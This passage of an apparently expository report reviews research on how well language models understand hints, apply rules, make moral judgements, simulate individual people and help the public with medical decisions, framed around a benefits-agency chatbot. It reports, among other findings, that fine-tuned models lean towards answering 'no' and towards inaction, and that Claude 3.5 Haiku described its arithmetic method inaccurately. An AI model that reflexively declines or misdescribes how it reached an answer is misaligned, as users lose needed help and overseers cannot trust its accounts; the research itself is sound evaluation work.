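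When they made mistakes, the models were also more likely than people to take words literally. For irony in Chinese, 76 percent of the models' errors were literal readings, compared with 15 percent of native speakers' errors (though the native speakers made only about 20 errors). When the models were prompted to reason about the speaker's state of mind, a smaller share of their errors were literal, but sometimes they switched to a different wrong answer.

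The best model, Gemini-3.5-Flash, nevertheless beat the native speakers on five of the six sets of longer dialogues. In English, it scored 78 percent on humour, compared with 66 percent for native speakers, and 95 percent on irony, compared with 85 percent. On replies that imply something indirectly, for instance by being oddly irrelevant, it scored 87 percent, compared with 79 percent. Google has since replaced that model with newer ones.

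Only ten native speakers took part in the study for each language, all from the University of Cambridge. The dialogues come from *The Big Bang Theory* and a popular Chinese series, and the scripts may have been in a model's training data. The researchers removed the characters' names but kept the wording, and the correct answer to each humour question is the original punchline. Memorisation is less likely to explain the model's 95 percent on the invented Chinese scenes, which the researchers had newly adapted from English. But all the questions list possible meanings to choose from, which a model would not have when interpreting a claimant's message.

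These results suggest that taking hints literally is now mainly a problem in smaller and older models. Performance in other languages is less even. The four models from Chinese developers did slightly better in Chinese than in English (71 versus 67 percent), while the four from Western developers did worse in Chinese (56 versus 66 percent). Gemini-3.5-Flash scored about 93 percent in both languages, so the drop came from the other three Western models, all Llama models.

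Evidence is much thinner for languages with less text online. Acharjee, Aich and Ali (2025), in *Does Language Model Understand Language?*, had people and models rate how similar two sentences were in meaning when they differed in features such as tense or negation. One Llama model's ratings fell within the normal human range for 45 percent of the English pairs but only 9 percent of the Bengali ones. The published scores imply that there were only 11 Bengali pairs, so 9 percent is one pair. An agency that serves Bengali speakers can't learn much from so small a sample, and would have to test its own chatbot in Bengali.

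Ambiguity is a different problem, because the right response may be to notice that a message has two readings. In 2023, Alisa Liu and colleagues asked models to spell out the possible meanings of ambiguous sentences. People judged 32 percent of GPT-4's answers correct, compared with 90 percent of the answers in the researchers' own dataset. GPT-4 is now long out of date, so its score is probably a poor guide to how current models would do.

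A later benchmark, QuestBench, comes closer to the question about the brother's cash. In 2025, Belinda Li, Been Kim and Zi Wang gave models problems that lacked exactly one necessary fact, and the models had to choose the question that would supply it. The best models did well on school mathematics but chose correctly only 40 to 50 percent of the time on logic and planning problems. They had trouble even with some problems they could solve when given the missing fact. Similarly, a chatbot might apply Arizona's rule correctly for someone who mentions Arizona but fail to ask the woman where she lives. Newer models may well be better at this, but an agency can't infer that from their scores on questions that include all the necessary facts.

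### Explaining a rule and applying it

A short exam can test a person's understanding because people misunderstand things in predictable ways. Someone who believes a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions will expose the mistake. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that this reasoning may fail for language models.

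Mancoridis and colleagues treat an interpretation of a concept as a function f that marks every possible example as valid or invalid, and write f* for the correct one. A set of questions S is a "keystone" if any human interpretation that agrees with f* on S must be f*. A person who answers all of S correctly has therefore understood the concept. But a model's interpretation might be one that no person would have, so it could agree with f* on all of S and still be wrong elsewhere. They call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

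Models and people find different things difficult. In *Humanity's First Exam*, the kinds of question that were hardest for people tended to be easiest for models. For example, people did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right.

To look for potemkins, the researchers asked seven models about 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time, but when they had to write or edit an example of a concept they had defined, they failed 40 percent of the time. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote a verse that didn't follow it, and then acknowledged that the words didn't rhyme.

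The reported failure rate for recognising examples was higher still, at 0.55, but the researchers had doubled it so that 1 would mean guessing. The models were actually wrong about 27 percent of the time. A critical blog post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that the doubling makes the numbers look worse. (The post goes too far and halves the rates for writing and editing as well, although the researchers had doubled only the rate for recognising examples.)

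The post's more important objection is that the study has no human comparison. Students often memorise definitions they can't apply, so a correct definition may be a poor keystone even for people. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of errors that, in their view, nobody who understood the concept would make, but these examples don't show how often people who can define a sonnet fail to write one.

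It is also hard to tell a false concept from an unreliable use of the right one. The researchers addressed this by asking models to judge examples that the models themselves had written. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64, while o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, scored 0.03, so language models need not be this inconsistent. But o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o on another test, where models wrote questions, answered them and graded the answers, so training models to reason had not removed the problem.

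All of these models are several generations old. The closest evidence on newer ones concerns a slightly different gap. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compares how well models judge whether an answer is acceptable with how well they list the acceptable answers. On one kind of task, with reasoning switched off, GPT-5.1 and a Claude Opus model scored 0.93 to 0.96 at judging. GPT-5.1 scored 0.26 lower at listing, and Opus 0.08 lower. Both models had large gaps when the task involved code. But people have gaps like this too, since almost anyone who can recognise the capitals of Europe would forget a few when listing them.

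*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026), a study of small open models, comes closer to the original finding. It used stories in which a character lacks some information, as when a shopper picks up a sealed tin without knowing that the food inside is mouldy. Llama-3.1-8B correctly stated what the character knew 99.4 percent of the time, but correctly predicted what the character would do only 28.9 percent of the time. Guessing between the two options would have scored 50 percent, so information that the character lacked probably drew the model to the wrong answer. Reminding the model of the character's state of mind raised the score to 63.2 percent, so some of its errors came from failing to use information it could already state.

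*KLEAR* (2026) measures the same kind of gap with questions in Korean that require similar knowledge but, at each higher level, more skill in applying it. Seven of the eight models did worse at the highest level than at the middle one. When the researchers supplied the necessary facts, all but one model scored 83 to 100 percent at the middle level, but scores at the highest level ranged from 63 to 94 percent. Adding statements that explained how to apply the facts improved every model's score at the highest level.

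This last result matters for public services because retrieval also works by supplying facts. A chatbot given Arizona's page on gifts and contributions may still misapply it to $100 from a brother. The potemkin study's practical advice therefore seems right even if its failure rates are out of date. An agency that wants to know whether a chatbot can apply the income rules should test it on households rather than rely on how well it explains the rules.

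### Reading a model's internal state

Researchers can also look for signs of understanding inside the model. As a model processes text, each layer of its network represents each token as a list of numbers called activations, often thousands of them. Researchers use a small program called a probe to try to read a particular fact from these numbers.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model distinguishes loans from gifts. She gives it many sentences about both and records the activations h at one layer. She then looks for weights w and a constant b that make

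P(loan | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

close to 1 for loans and close to 0 for gifts. If the probe also works on new sentences, the activations contain information about the difference.

A probe that can tell loans from gifts using a model's activations doesn't yet show that the model itself distinguishes them or uses the distinction. The activations preserve much of the original text, so the probe may be detecting the word "loan". A more powerful probe might itself learn to tell loans from gifts. Researchers can check for this by training the same probe on an untrained network's activations, or on randomly assigned labels, and seeing whether it does nearly as well.

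Even a probe that passes these checks may detect information that the rest of the network doesn't use. In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues removed various kinds of grammatical information from a language model's activations and measured how much worse its predictions became. How easily a probe could detect a property poorly predicted how much the model relied on it.

An intervention directly tests whether the model uses a representation. The researcher changes the activations, for instance by moving them along w from "gift" towards "loan", and leaves the text alone. If the model's answer changes from "the money counts as income" to "it doesn't", that is what one would expect if the model used that representation.

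The best-known example involves the board game Othello, in which players place black and white discs and flip their opponent's. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves, without giving it the board or the rules. It learned to predict legal moves almost without error. A probe could read the contents of each square from the model's activations with an error rate of 1.7 percent, compared with about 26 percent for an untrained network. When the researchers altered the activations to flip a disc on this internal board, the model predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. This worked even for positions that can't occur in a real game, which the model could not have memorised.

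Simple probes like the one in the formula failed on Othello-GPT at first, so Li's team used a more complex kind. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that simple probes worked well when trained to distinguish "my disc" from "my opponent's disc" instead of black from white. A probe can fail because the researcher chose different categories from the ones the model uses, so its failure is weak evidence that the information is missing.

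Language is much messier than Othello, which has 64 squares and a few rules. In a study published in 2025, Anthropic researchers replaced parts of the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku with an approximation that is easier to read. The approximation is built from "features", many of which become active for a recognisable concept, and the researchers traced how these features influenced one another. They asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Many of the same features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three languages, and other features determined the language of the reply. When the researchers replaced the feature for opposites with one for synonyms, the model gave a synonym in each language.

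This is some of the best evidence that a language model can use concepts that aren't tied to particular words. It also suggests how a chatbot could apply what it learned from English benefits manuals to a question in Spanish. Shared concepts don't guarantee equal service, though, as the Llama models' results in Chinese show. The researchers said the method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and its approximation may leave out important mechanisms.

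The same study offers a possible explanation for potemkins. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. If a model uses different mechanisms to explain a method and to carry it out, it is less surprising that it can do one well and the other badly.

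An AI system can also make good predictions with a poor model of the world. In another 2025 study, Keyon Vafa, who also worked on the potemkin paper, and three colleagues trained a model on simulated orbits of planets. It predicted the planets' next positions very accurately. If it had learned Newton's law of gravity, it should have been able to use the law for a related task, so the researchers trained it a little further to predict the forces on the planets. It got the forces wrong. The formula that best described its predictions differed from Newton's and changed from one sample of solar systems to another. The model resembled the system that stores past measurements of falling objects more than the one that contains an equation.

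They also trained models on Othello and studied how those models extended what they learned in further training. The models tended to treat two positions alike if the same moves were legal in both, even when the boards were different. This is compatible with the earlier findings that Othello-GPT's activations contained nearly the whole board and that changing them changed its moves, because a model may still rely on a cruder summary when it learns something new. An intervention shows that a representation affects one kind of output, but the model may not use it for others.

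These small models each learned one narrow task, so the results may not apply to today's assistants, which learn from far more varied text. But the approach could be useful for testing a benefits chatbot. An auditor could change one fact in a case at a time, such as cash to a gift card or Georgia to Arizona, and check that the answer changes when the rules require it. The auditor would also change facts that make no difference, such as the brother's name, and check that the answer stays the same.

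## Tests of moral judgement and of predicting what people value

Researchers use several kinds of test to measure how well language models capture what people value, and these are easy to confuse. Some tests describe a situation and check whether the model judges it as most people would. Others ask people to rate a model's moral advice, or have the model predict how a particular person would answer a survey. A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. It might correctly predict that most people think claimants should report cash gifts, and write advice that readers find wise, but fail to predict whether the woman minds telling the agency about her brother.

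### Judging cases as most people would

Early work relied on large collections of human judgements. The ETHICS dataset, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020, contains more than 130,000 short scenarios about justice, duty, virtue, wellbeing and everyday morality. In one, someone feeds expired meat to a neighbour's dog, and the model must judge whether this was clearly wrong. In 2021, Liwei Jiang and colleagues trained a model called Delphi on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations that includes material from ETHICS.

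English speakers in the United States, Canada and the UK wrote and rated the ETHICS scenarios, and the researchers discarded any scenario the raters disagreed on. A high score therefore means that a model agrees with these raters about fairly clear cases. Jiang and colleagues likewise presented the Norm Bank as a record of what its participants thought, not as a guide to right and wrong.

Delphi learned from examples that people had labelled. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, tested whether pretrained models already know enough to do without the labels. Their method starts with a few moral claims and labels them true or false at random. It then repeatedly proposes a label for a new claim, or a different label for an old one, and usually keeps the change only if it raises a score. In outline, the score is

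Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims) − a penalty for contradictions

Here xᵢ is a claim, yᵢ is its label, and P is the probability that the pretrained model gives to that label. The search uses no human judgement. It scores a set of labels highly if the model assigns each one a high probability based on all the others. The penalty applies if one label marks A as better than B and another marks B as better than A.

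For each of four open models, the resulting labels matched people's on at least 81 percent of a sample from the Norm Bank. The chatbot versions of the same models did worse when asked directly. On everyday morality in ETHICS, the pretrained Mistral-7B model improved from 67 to 96 percent, but it improved only from 49 to 60 percent at judging which of two experiences was more pleasant. Models trained further on their own labels did about as well as models trained on human labels.

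This supports the idea that models learn many shared assumptions about right and wrong from people's writing. Alizadeh and colleagues describe the ability as latent moral reasoning, but they measured only whether the labels matched. Both collections had also been public for years, and some ETHICS scenarios come from Reddit, so the models' pretraining data may have included some of the answers.

The researchers also checked the models for prejudice with 8,094 statements that a certain group has a certain right, for example that poor people have the right to own property. Pretrained models failed to affirm 12 percent of these, chatbots 10 percent, and the new method 4 percent. All of them failed much less often when the wording was that the group *should* have the right, so some of the failures may be accurate reports that a group lacks a right in practice.

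In harder cases, several values conflict and reasonable people disagree. *D2VBench* (Hao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) contains 10,000 everyday dilemmas in Chinese. In one, a pesticide dealer faces a ban on the toxic products that his family has sold for three generations. His father calls switching to safer ones a betrayal, and his competitors threaten a boycott. The tested model replies in its own words, and two other models match the reply to one or more of four possible actions. For each action, people had listed about 13 points that a reply could cover, such as its consequences, its risks and how to carry it out. The score is the percentage of these points that the reply covers.

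GPT-5.1 scored highest of the eight models, at about 66 out of 100, and the lowest scored about 55. On average, the models scored 63 to 64 on justifying an action and on saying who was responsible, but only 52 to 53 on whether the action was feasible. This is a practical weakness for a public service, because its users probably need more help with what to do than with why to do it.

However, the score mostly measures how thorough a reply is and shows little about whether the model chose well. Hao and colleagues give extra weight to the action that best fits widely accepted values, but their formula averages only over the actions that a reply matches. A reply that recommends only the best action and covers 8 of its 13 points scores 62, the same as one that recommends only the worst action and covers 8 of 13. The four actions also leave out some sensible replies. In a sample of 100 replies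 that matched none of them, 62 recommended the police, the courts or another formal channel, which could be the right advice in some of these dilemmas.

### Advice that people rate highly

Thoroughness may also help explain why people like models' moral advice. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 US adults rated GPT-4's moral evaluations above those of people, without knowing which were which. The human evaluations came from university students, so the comparison was not very demanding.

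Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, compared GPT-4o with a stronger adviser, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times column "The Ethicist". They asked GPT-4o for advice on 50 dilemmas from the column. The 900 raters judged its advice to be more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, as Scientific American reported. Nuance was the only quality on which the two did not differ significantly, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*.

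These results are good evidence that many people would welcome advice from a model, but much weaker evidence that the advice is sound. The raters hadn't written to the column and didn't have to live with the consequences of following the advice. They may also have responded to the writing. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to Aharoni and colleagues, argues that the model's style accounts for its high ratings. Training on human feedback rewards answers that look better to raters, so a model trained this way is likely to do well on a test that uses the same kind of judgement.

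### Verdicts that change for the wrong reasons

Researchers can also test advice by changing something that shouldn't matter and seeing whether the advice changes. People tend to judge harmful actions more harshly than equally harmful failures to act, which psychologists call omission bias. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared four models with 285 people on 22 dilemmas, then repeated the omission bias test with another 490 people. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, preferred inaction more strongly than the people did.

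All the models except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no" whichever way the question was put. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A model might answer "no" when asked whether the caller should leave the call to help, and also when asked whether the caller should stay on the call instead of helping. The woman with the cash gift could likewise be told "no" if she asked "Should I report it?" one day and "Should I leave it off the form?" the next.

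Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* that the chatbot version of Llama had both biases, but the version with only pretraining had neither. So the training that makes a model polite and cautious may also have made its moral advice worse.

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) measured omission bias with more dilemmas and more models in *OMIT the Action*. They wrote two versions of each of 218 dilemmas. In one dilemma, a driver has hit a deer, and a friend knows how to end its suffering. In the first version, the friend will kill the deer only if the driver says to. In the second, the friend will kill it unless the driver objects. Someone who wants to end the deer's suffering should tell the friend to proceed in the first version and not object in the second. Someone who answers "no" both times, neither telling the friend to proceed nor objecting, lets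 the deer suffer in the first version and die in the second. The table shows how often some of the models answered "no" both times.

| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 5% | 46% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |

A coin toss would give "no" to both a quarter of the time, so the models at the top of the table have a real preference for inaction. In all three families that Lee and colleagues compared, the larger model had a weaker preference for inaction. Gemini 2.0 Flash seems to have the opposite preference. The rates are higher than for typical dilemmas because the researchers picked ones on which simulated philosophers disagreed. The average rate was 30 percent for the chosen dilemmas, compared with about 17 percent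 across all 657 usable ones.

Asking a model to state a moral principle before it answered reduced the bias on average. Asking it to answer, argue against its answer and then answer again made the bias worse, perhaps because the first answer had committed it to doing nothing.

Answering "no" to both versions is not always a mistake. Many people think it matters who acts, and a driver might reasonably refuse both to give a friend such an order and to overrule the friend's decision. But this doesn't justify a model answering "no" to both questions about the roommate, because those questions differ only in wording. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that even renaming the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's verdicts.

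Irrelevant details can also change models' moral judgements. Some psychologists have reported that people are more helpful when they smell cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) tested for a similar effect in models by putting a short, unrelated passage before each moral question, describing something such as a foul smell or a pleasant picnic. Unpleasant passages made a small Llama model 30 percentage points less likely to choose the action that was clearly right. Neutral passages had nearly as large an effect, so most of the drop came from adding any text at all. Unpleasant passages also made a small Gemma model 48 points more likely to call everyday behaviour wrong, but neutral passages had no such effect, so in this case the unpleasantness itself mattered.

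Three of the four models were small, and in most tests the models had to answer without reasoning first. Larger models that reason may well answer more consistently. Still, people who write to a benefits agency often include such details, and a woman who mentions that her kitchen has flooded should get the same answer about her brother's cash as one who doesn't.

A model may also mix up different kinds of "good". Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, wrote sentences about 17 actions that ranged from very good to very bad, and gave each sentence between zero and four grammatical mistakes. People easily rated the grammar separately from the morality, but many open models had trouble doing so. On a grammar scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5 7B gave −3.77 to a flawless sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop and 9.29 to a sentence about spending retirement savings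 on clean water.

Closed models kept their judgements of grammar separate from morality, but not their judgements of price. GPT-5.4 nano rated objects as less valuable if they appeared in a sentence about wrongdoing. Its ratings correlated at 0.46 with the morality of the action and at 0.60 with the actual price. When the researchers reversed the direction that represents morality in the activations of some of the open models, the grammar and price ratings became more accurate, so the moral content had been interfering. If an agency used such a model to check whether applications were complete, the model might mark down people who admitted to something discreditable.

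In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026), Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and co-authors at Google DeepMind and several universities distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them because of morally relevant considerations. The distinction fits the findings above, since a model that gives the right verdict until somebody mentions a foul smell has performed well on the original question without being competent. They argue that evidence of competence is probably the best guide to whether a model will behave well at scale. UAB, one co-author's university, gives the allocation of organs for transplant as an example of the stakes.

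Haas and colleagues recommend both adversarial tests, which try to expose verdicts that rest on the wrong considerations, and confirmatory tests, which look for positive evidence that the model is using the right ones. For a benefits chatbot, the flooded kitchen could serve as an adversarial test, and a brother who has asked the woman to keep his gift private could serve as a confirmatory one. Someone still has to decide which considerations are relevant. Haas and colleagues acknowledge that people around the world disagree about this, so a model that serves all of them can't be tested against a single answer key.

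### Predicting one person's answers

Researchers can test how well a model predicts what someone thinks without deciding which moral views are right, because the person's own answer counts as the correct one. They ask people survey questions, then give the model other information about each person and have it answer as that person would, without seeing the real answers. Accuracy is the share of answers that match. For answers on a scale, researchers can also measure the average distance between prediction and answer, or the correlation between them across people. A high correlation means that the model tends to predict higher answers for people who give higher answers, even if all its predictions are too high.

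People don't always agree with themselves, so perfect accuracy isn't a fair target. A careful study therefore puts the same questions to the same people again, usually after a couple of weeks. It can then report relative accuracy:

relative accuracy = (how often the model matches the person) / (how often the person matches their own earlier answers)

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI system interview 1,052 US adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. They then gave the transcripts to a language model. The 2024 version reported a relative accuracy of 85 percent on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The researchers have since repeated the work with Claude Opus 5.5, removing survey questions that overlapped substantially with the interview.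 They also tried giving the model people's answers to other survey questions.

| How the prediction was made | Matches the person's answer |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% |
| Most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with the interview | 69.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

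The best of these predictions has a relative accuracy of 92 percent (72.8/79.5), but giving everyone the most common answer already achieves 75 percent. With the interview and survey answers, the model closes about two-thirds of the gap between that crude method and people's own consistency, but with only facts such as age, race and party, it closes about a twentieth. An agency that used a model to predict the views of "a low-income mother in Georgia" would learn little about her beyond what most people think.

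With only a fifth of the interview, the language model reached 67.1 percent. Decision trees, a much older technique, reached 72.6 percent using people's demographics and other survey answers, but they first had to be trained on other participants' answers to the same question. The language model didn't need that training, so it could be more useful when an agency has a question nobody has asked before.

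The interviews didn't help predict what people did with real money. In five economic games, in which people chose, for example, how much to share with a stranger, none of the simulations did better than predicting that everyone would make the average choice. A two-hour interview may not reveal how people weigh their own interests against other people's.

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a more varied test. They built "digital twins", language models that each imitate a particular person, using that person's answers to over 500 questions. They then invited the people back for 19 new studies on topics such as privacy, creativity and hiring by algorithm. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between the twins' answers and the people's was only 0.20. For twins given only demographic facts, it was about 0.15.

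The average distance between prediction and answer hardly improved. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the full twins scored 0.748, the demographic ones 0.746, and a model given no information about the person 0.734. Peng and colleagues explain how correlation can rise when this score doesn't. Suppose one person rates her lack of control over her life at 2 and another at 4. Demographic twins might predict 3 for both, and full twins 3 and 5. Each prediction is off by one point, but only the full twins' predictions put the two people in the right order.

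The researchers tried other models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and the best correlation they got was 0.23. Results for Claude Opus 5.5 are better partly because the questions are easier. The General Social Survey covers politics, religion and family, and the interviews contained direct answers to about a tenth of its questions and a basis for inferring the answers to about four-tenths. Many of the questions for the twins were about new situations. People's answers to such questions may also be less stable, which would limit how well anyone could predict them. A model can probably guess the woman's views on welfare spending quite well if she has talked about her life, but her reaction to an unfamiliar letter from the agency would be harder to predict.

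### Averages, individuals and minorities

An agency might not need to predict individual answers if it only wants to know what claimants think overall. But what makes a model good at one of these tasks can make it bad at the other. Suppose 1,000 claimants are asked whether the chatbot should mention the landlord rule. In one group of 900, 70 percent say yes. In the other group of 100, perhaps recent immigrants who fear any attention from the authorities, only 20 percent do. Overall, 65 percent say yes. The table compares three simple ways to simulate the claimants' answers.

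| Method | Predicted "yes" (truth: 65%) | Correct overall | Correct in the large group | Correct in the small group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone says yes | 100% | 65% | 70% | 20% |
| A random 65% say yes | 65% | 54.5% | 56% | 41% |
| Everyone follows their group's majority | 90% | 71% | 70% | 80% |

The random method matches the overall level of support exactly but is the least accurate at predicting individuals' answers. Predicting that everyone agrees with their group's majority is the most accurate for individuals, but it overstates support by 25 points and is wrong about all 290 people who disagree with most of their group. Predicting that everyone says yes has respectable overall accuracy but is wrong about four in five members of the small group.

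Real simulations show similar problems. The twins' answers varied less than people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes. This is partly to be expected, because when little is known about a person, the prediction that minimises the average squared error is close to the average. Good predictions therefore vary less than the answers they predict. The reduced variation becomes a problem when somebody treats the predictions as a sample of real people. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* reports a dilemma on which people split almost evenly between three options, while both of the models tested chose the same one.

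Models also exaggerate how closely people's opinions follow their political ideology. Park and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.26 between ideology and other attitudes among real participants. The correlation was 0.57 when models simulated participants from demographic facts, and still 0.38 when they used interviews and survey answers. A simulated public would therefore contain too few conservatives who want more generous food benefits and too few liberals who want stricter checks, and such people could be important to a compromise.

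Even when a model's ratings correlate strongly with people's average ratings, they can still miss those averages. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes how two OpenAI models compared with 940 people who rated 60 situations. The models' ratings correlated strongly with people's averages but differed clearly from them in 52 of the situations. The models rated good actions as better, and bad actions as worse, than people did. Both models, GPT-4o and an even older one, are now out of date, but the twins also missed the human average by about a third of a standard deviation. Peng and colleagues estimate that the twins' average was about as accurate as the average of ten real people, so an agency could often do as well by phoning ten claimants at random.

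The twins were less accurate for people with lower incomes, less education or strong political views, which is a serious weakness for a service whose users are mostly poor. More detailed information about each person seems to help. When Claude Opus 5.5 had both the interview and the survey answers, its accuracy differed between income groups by 2.6 points, compared with 3.7 points when it had only demographic facts. The consistency of people's own answers over two weeks differed between income groups by 3.9 points, so the remaining gap was no larger than this inconsistency would lead one to expect. But collecting the information took each person hours, and people willing to talk to an AI interviewer for two hours may not be typical of those who find the agency hardest to deal with.

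On questions with correct answers, such as those about the fees that companies add to prices, the twins also tended to show perfect knowledge where people did not. If an agency tested a new letter on simulated claimants, they would probably understand it better than real claimants, and the agency would miss the confusion it was looking for. Researchers who test medical chatbots on simulated patients face the same risk.

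### Survey answers and considered values

Even a simulation that matched every answer would reproduce only what people said in a survey. A retest shows whether an answer is stable, but people can repeat an answer they haven't thought through. Someone might say twice, two weeks apart, that claimants should report every gift, then change her mind when she learns that a bag of groceries from a sister could count as one. A perfect prediction of people's first answers would also have missed the movement towards agreement in the Habermas Machine experiments.

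A person's measured consistency also falls if she thinks about a question between the two surveys and changes her answer for a good reason, just as it would if she carelessly ticked the wrong box. The 20 percent of answers that changed in two weeks probably include both kinds of change. To tell them apart, researchers would have to ask people why they changed their answers, and perhaps give them relevant facts and opposing arguments first.

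Using experts instead of the public doesn't avoid the problem. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* discusses MedEthEx, an early program that learned from the judgements of a single medical ethicist. It could at best predict what that ethicist would advise, and it had no way to learn from two ethicists who disagreed.

Even if a model correctly predicts that the woman wouldn't mind the agency contacting her brother, the agency should still ask her permission, partly because she may want a say whatever her answer would be. Asking people is especially important when the question is about AI. The digital twins' responses were more favourable to algorithmic hiring than those of the people they imitated, and their ratings of targeted advertising were less likely to describe it as intrusive. An agency that asked simulated claimants whether they would like a chatbot could easily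 get a more favourable answer than real claimants would give.

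## Randomised trials with people who use the systems

If simulated claimants are a poor guide to real ones, an agency has to test its chatbot with real people. A benchmark gives a model a complete question and scores the answer. Someone using the same model has to decide what to type, interpret the reply and choose what to do, and the help can fail at any of these steps. A randomised trial scores the person's final decision, so it measures how well the person and the system perform together.

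Suppose people give a chatbot the facts it needs 80 percent of the time, the chatbot then answers correctly 95 percent of the time, and people follow a correct answer 70 percent of the time. A benchmark measures only the second of these rates. About 53 percent of people get the right result with the chatbot's help (0.8 × 0.95 × 0.7). Raising the chatbot's accuracy to 100 percent would increase this only to 56 percent, while getting everyone to supply the facts would increase it to 67 percent.

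### Medical advice for the public

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms at home. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Each scenario included irrelevant details, so participants had to work out what mattered.

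The researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults and randomly assigned them to one of four groups. Three groups used a chatbot built on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service (NHS) website. For each scenario, participants chose a level of care and named the conditions they had considered. Most completed two scenarios, which gave 600 answers per group.

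The researchers also gave each scenario directly to the models. The table compares what the models did alone with what they told participants.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, alone | Mentioned one to the participant | Chose the right level of care, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

On average, the models alone named a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time. Participants who used them did so less than 34.5 percent of the time, whichever model they had. The control group's odds of doing so were 1.76 times those of participants who used a model, which implies a success rate of a little under half.

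Choosing the right level of care probably matters more to a patient than naming the condition, and the chatbots made no measurable difference to that choice. Participants with a chatbot chose correctly less than 44.2 percent of the time, about the same as the control group. Guessing would have been right 20 percent of the time. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. Even when given the whole scenario, the models themselves chose the right level of care only 56.3 percent of the time.

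### Where the information was lost

The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition much less often in conversation than when they were given the full scenario, so participants probably left out some of the necessary facts. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Participants mentioned more symptoms later in seven of those 16 conversations, sometimes because the chatbot asked, but not in the other nine.

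Participants also often left out correct conditions that the chatbot had suggested. Even if every correct answer came from the chatbot, only about half of the participants who saw a relevant condition named one. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 percent were right. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7 percent were right, so they did only slightly better than if they had chosen from the chatbot's suggestions at random.

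The chatbots also made mistakes. In two of the 30 conversations, a chatbot gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones as the participant supplied more detail. In two others, the chatbot focused on a minor term in the message, such as "Saudi Arabia". One chatbot recommended both an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number to a participant in the UK.

Two participants described the same dangerous bleed around the brain to GPT-4o in similar words. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and trouble with light, but only the second said that the headache came on suddenly. The chatbot told the first to rest in a dark, quiet room and the second to go to an emergency room, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). A sudden start is an important clue, so it was reasonable for the chatbot to react to it, but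 a doctor who heard the first description would have asked how the headache began.

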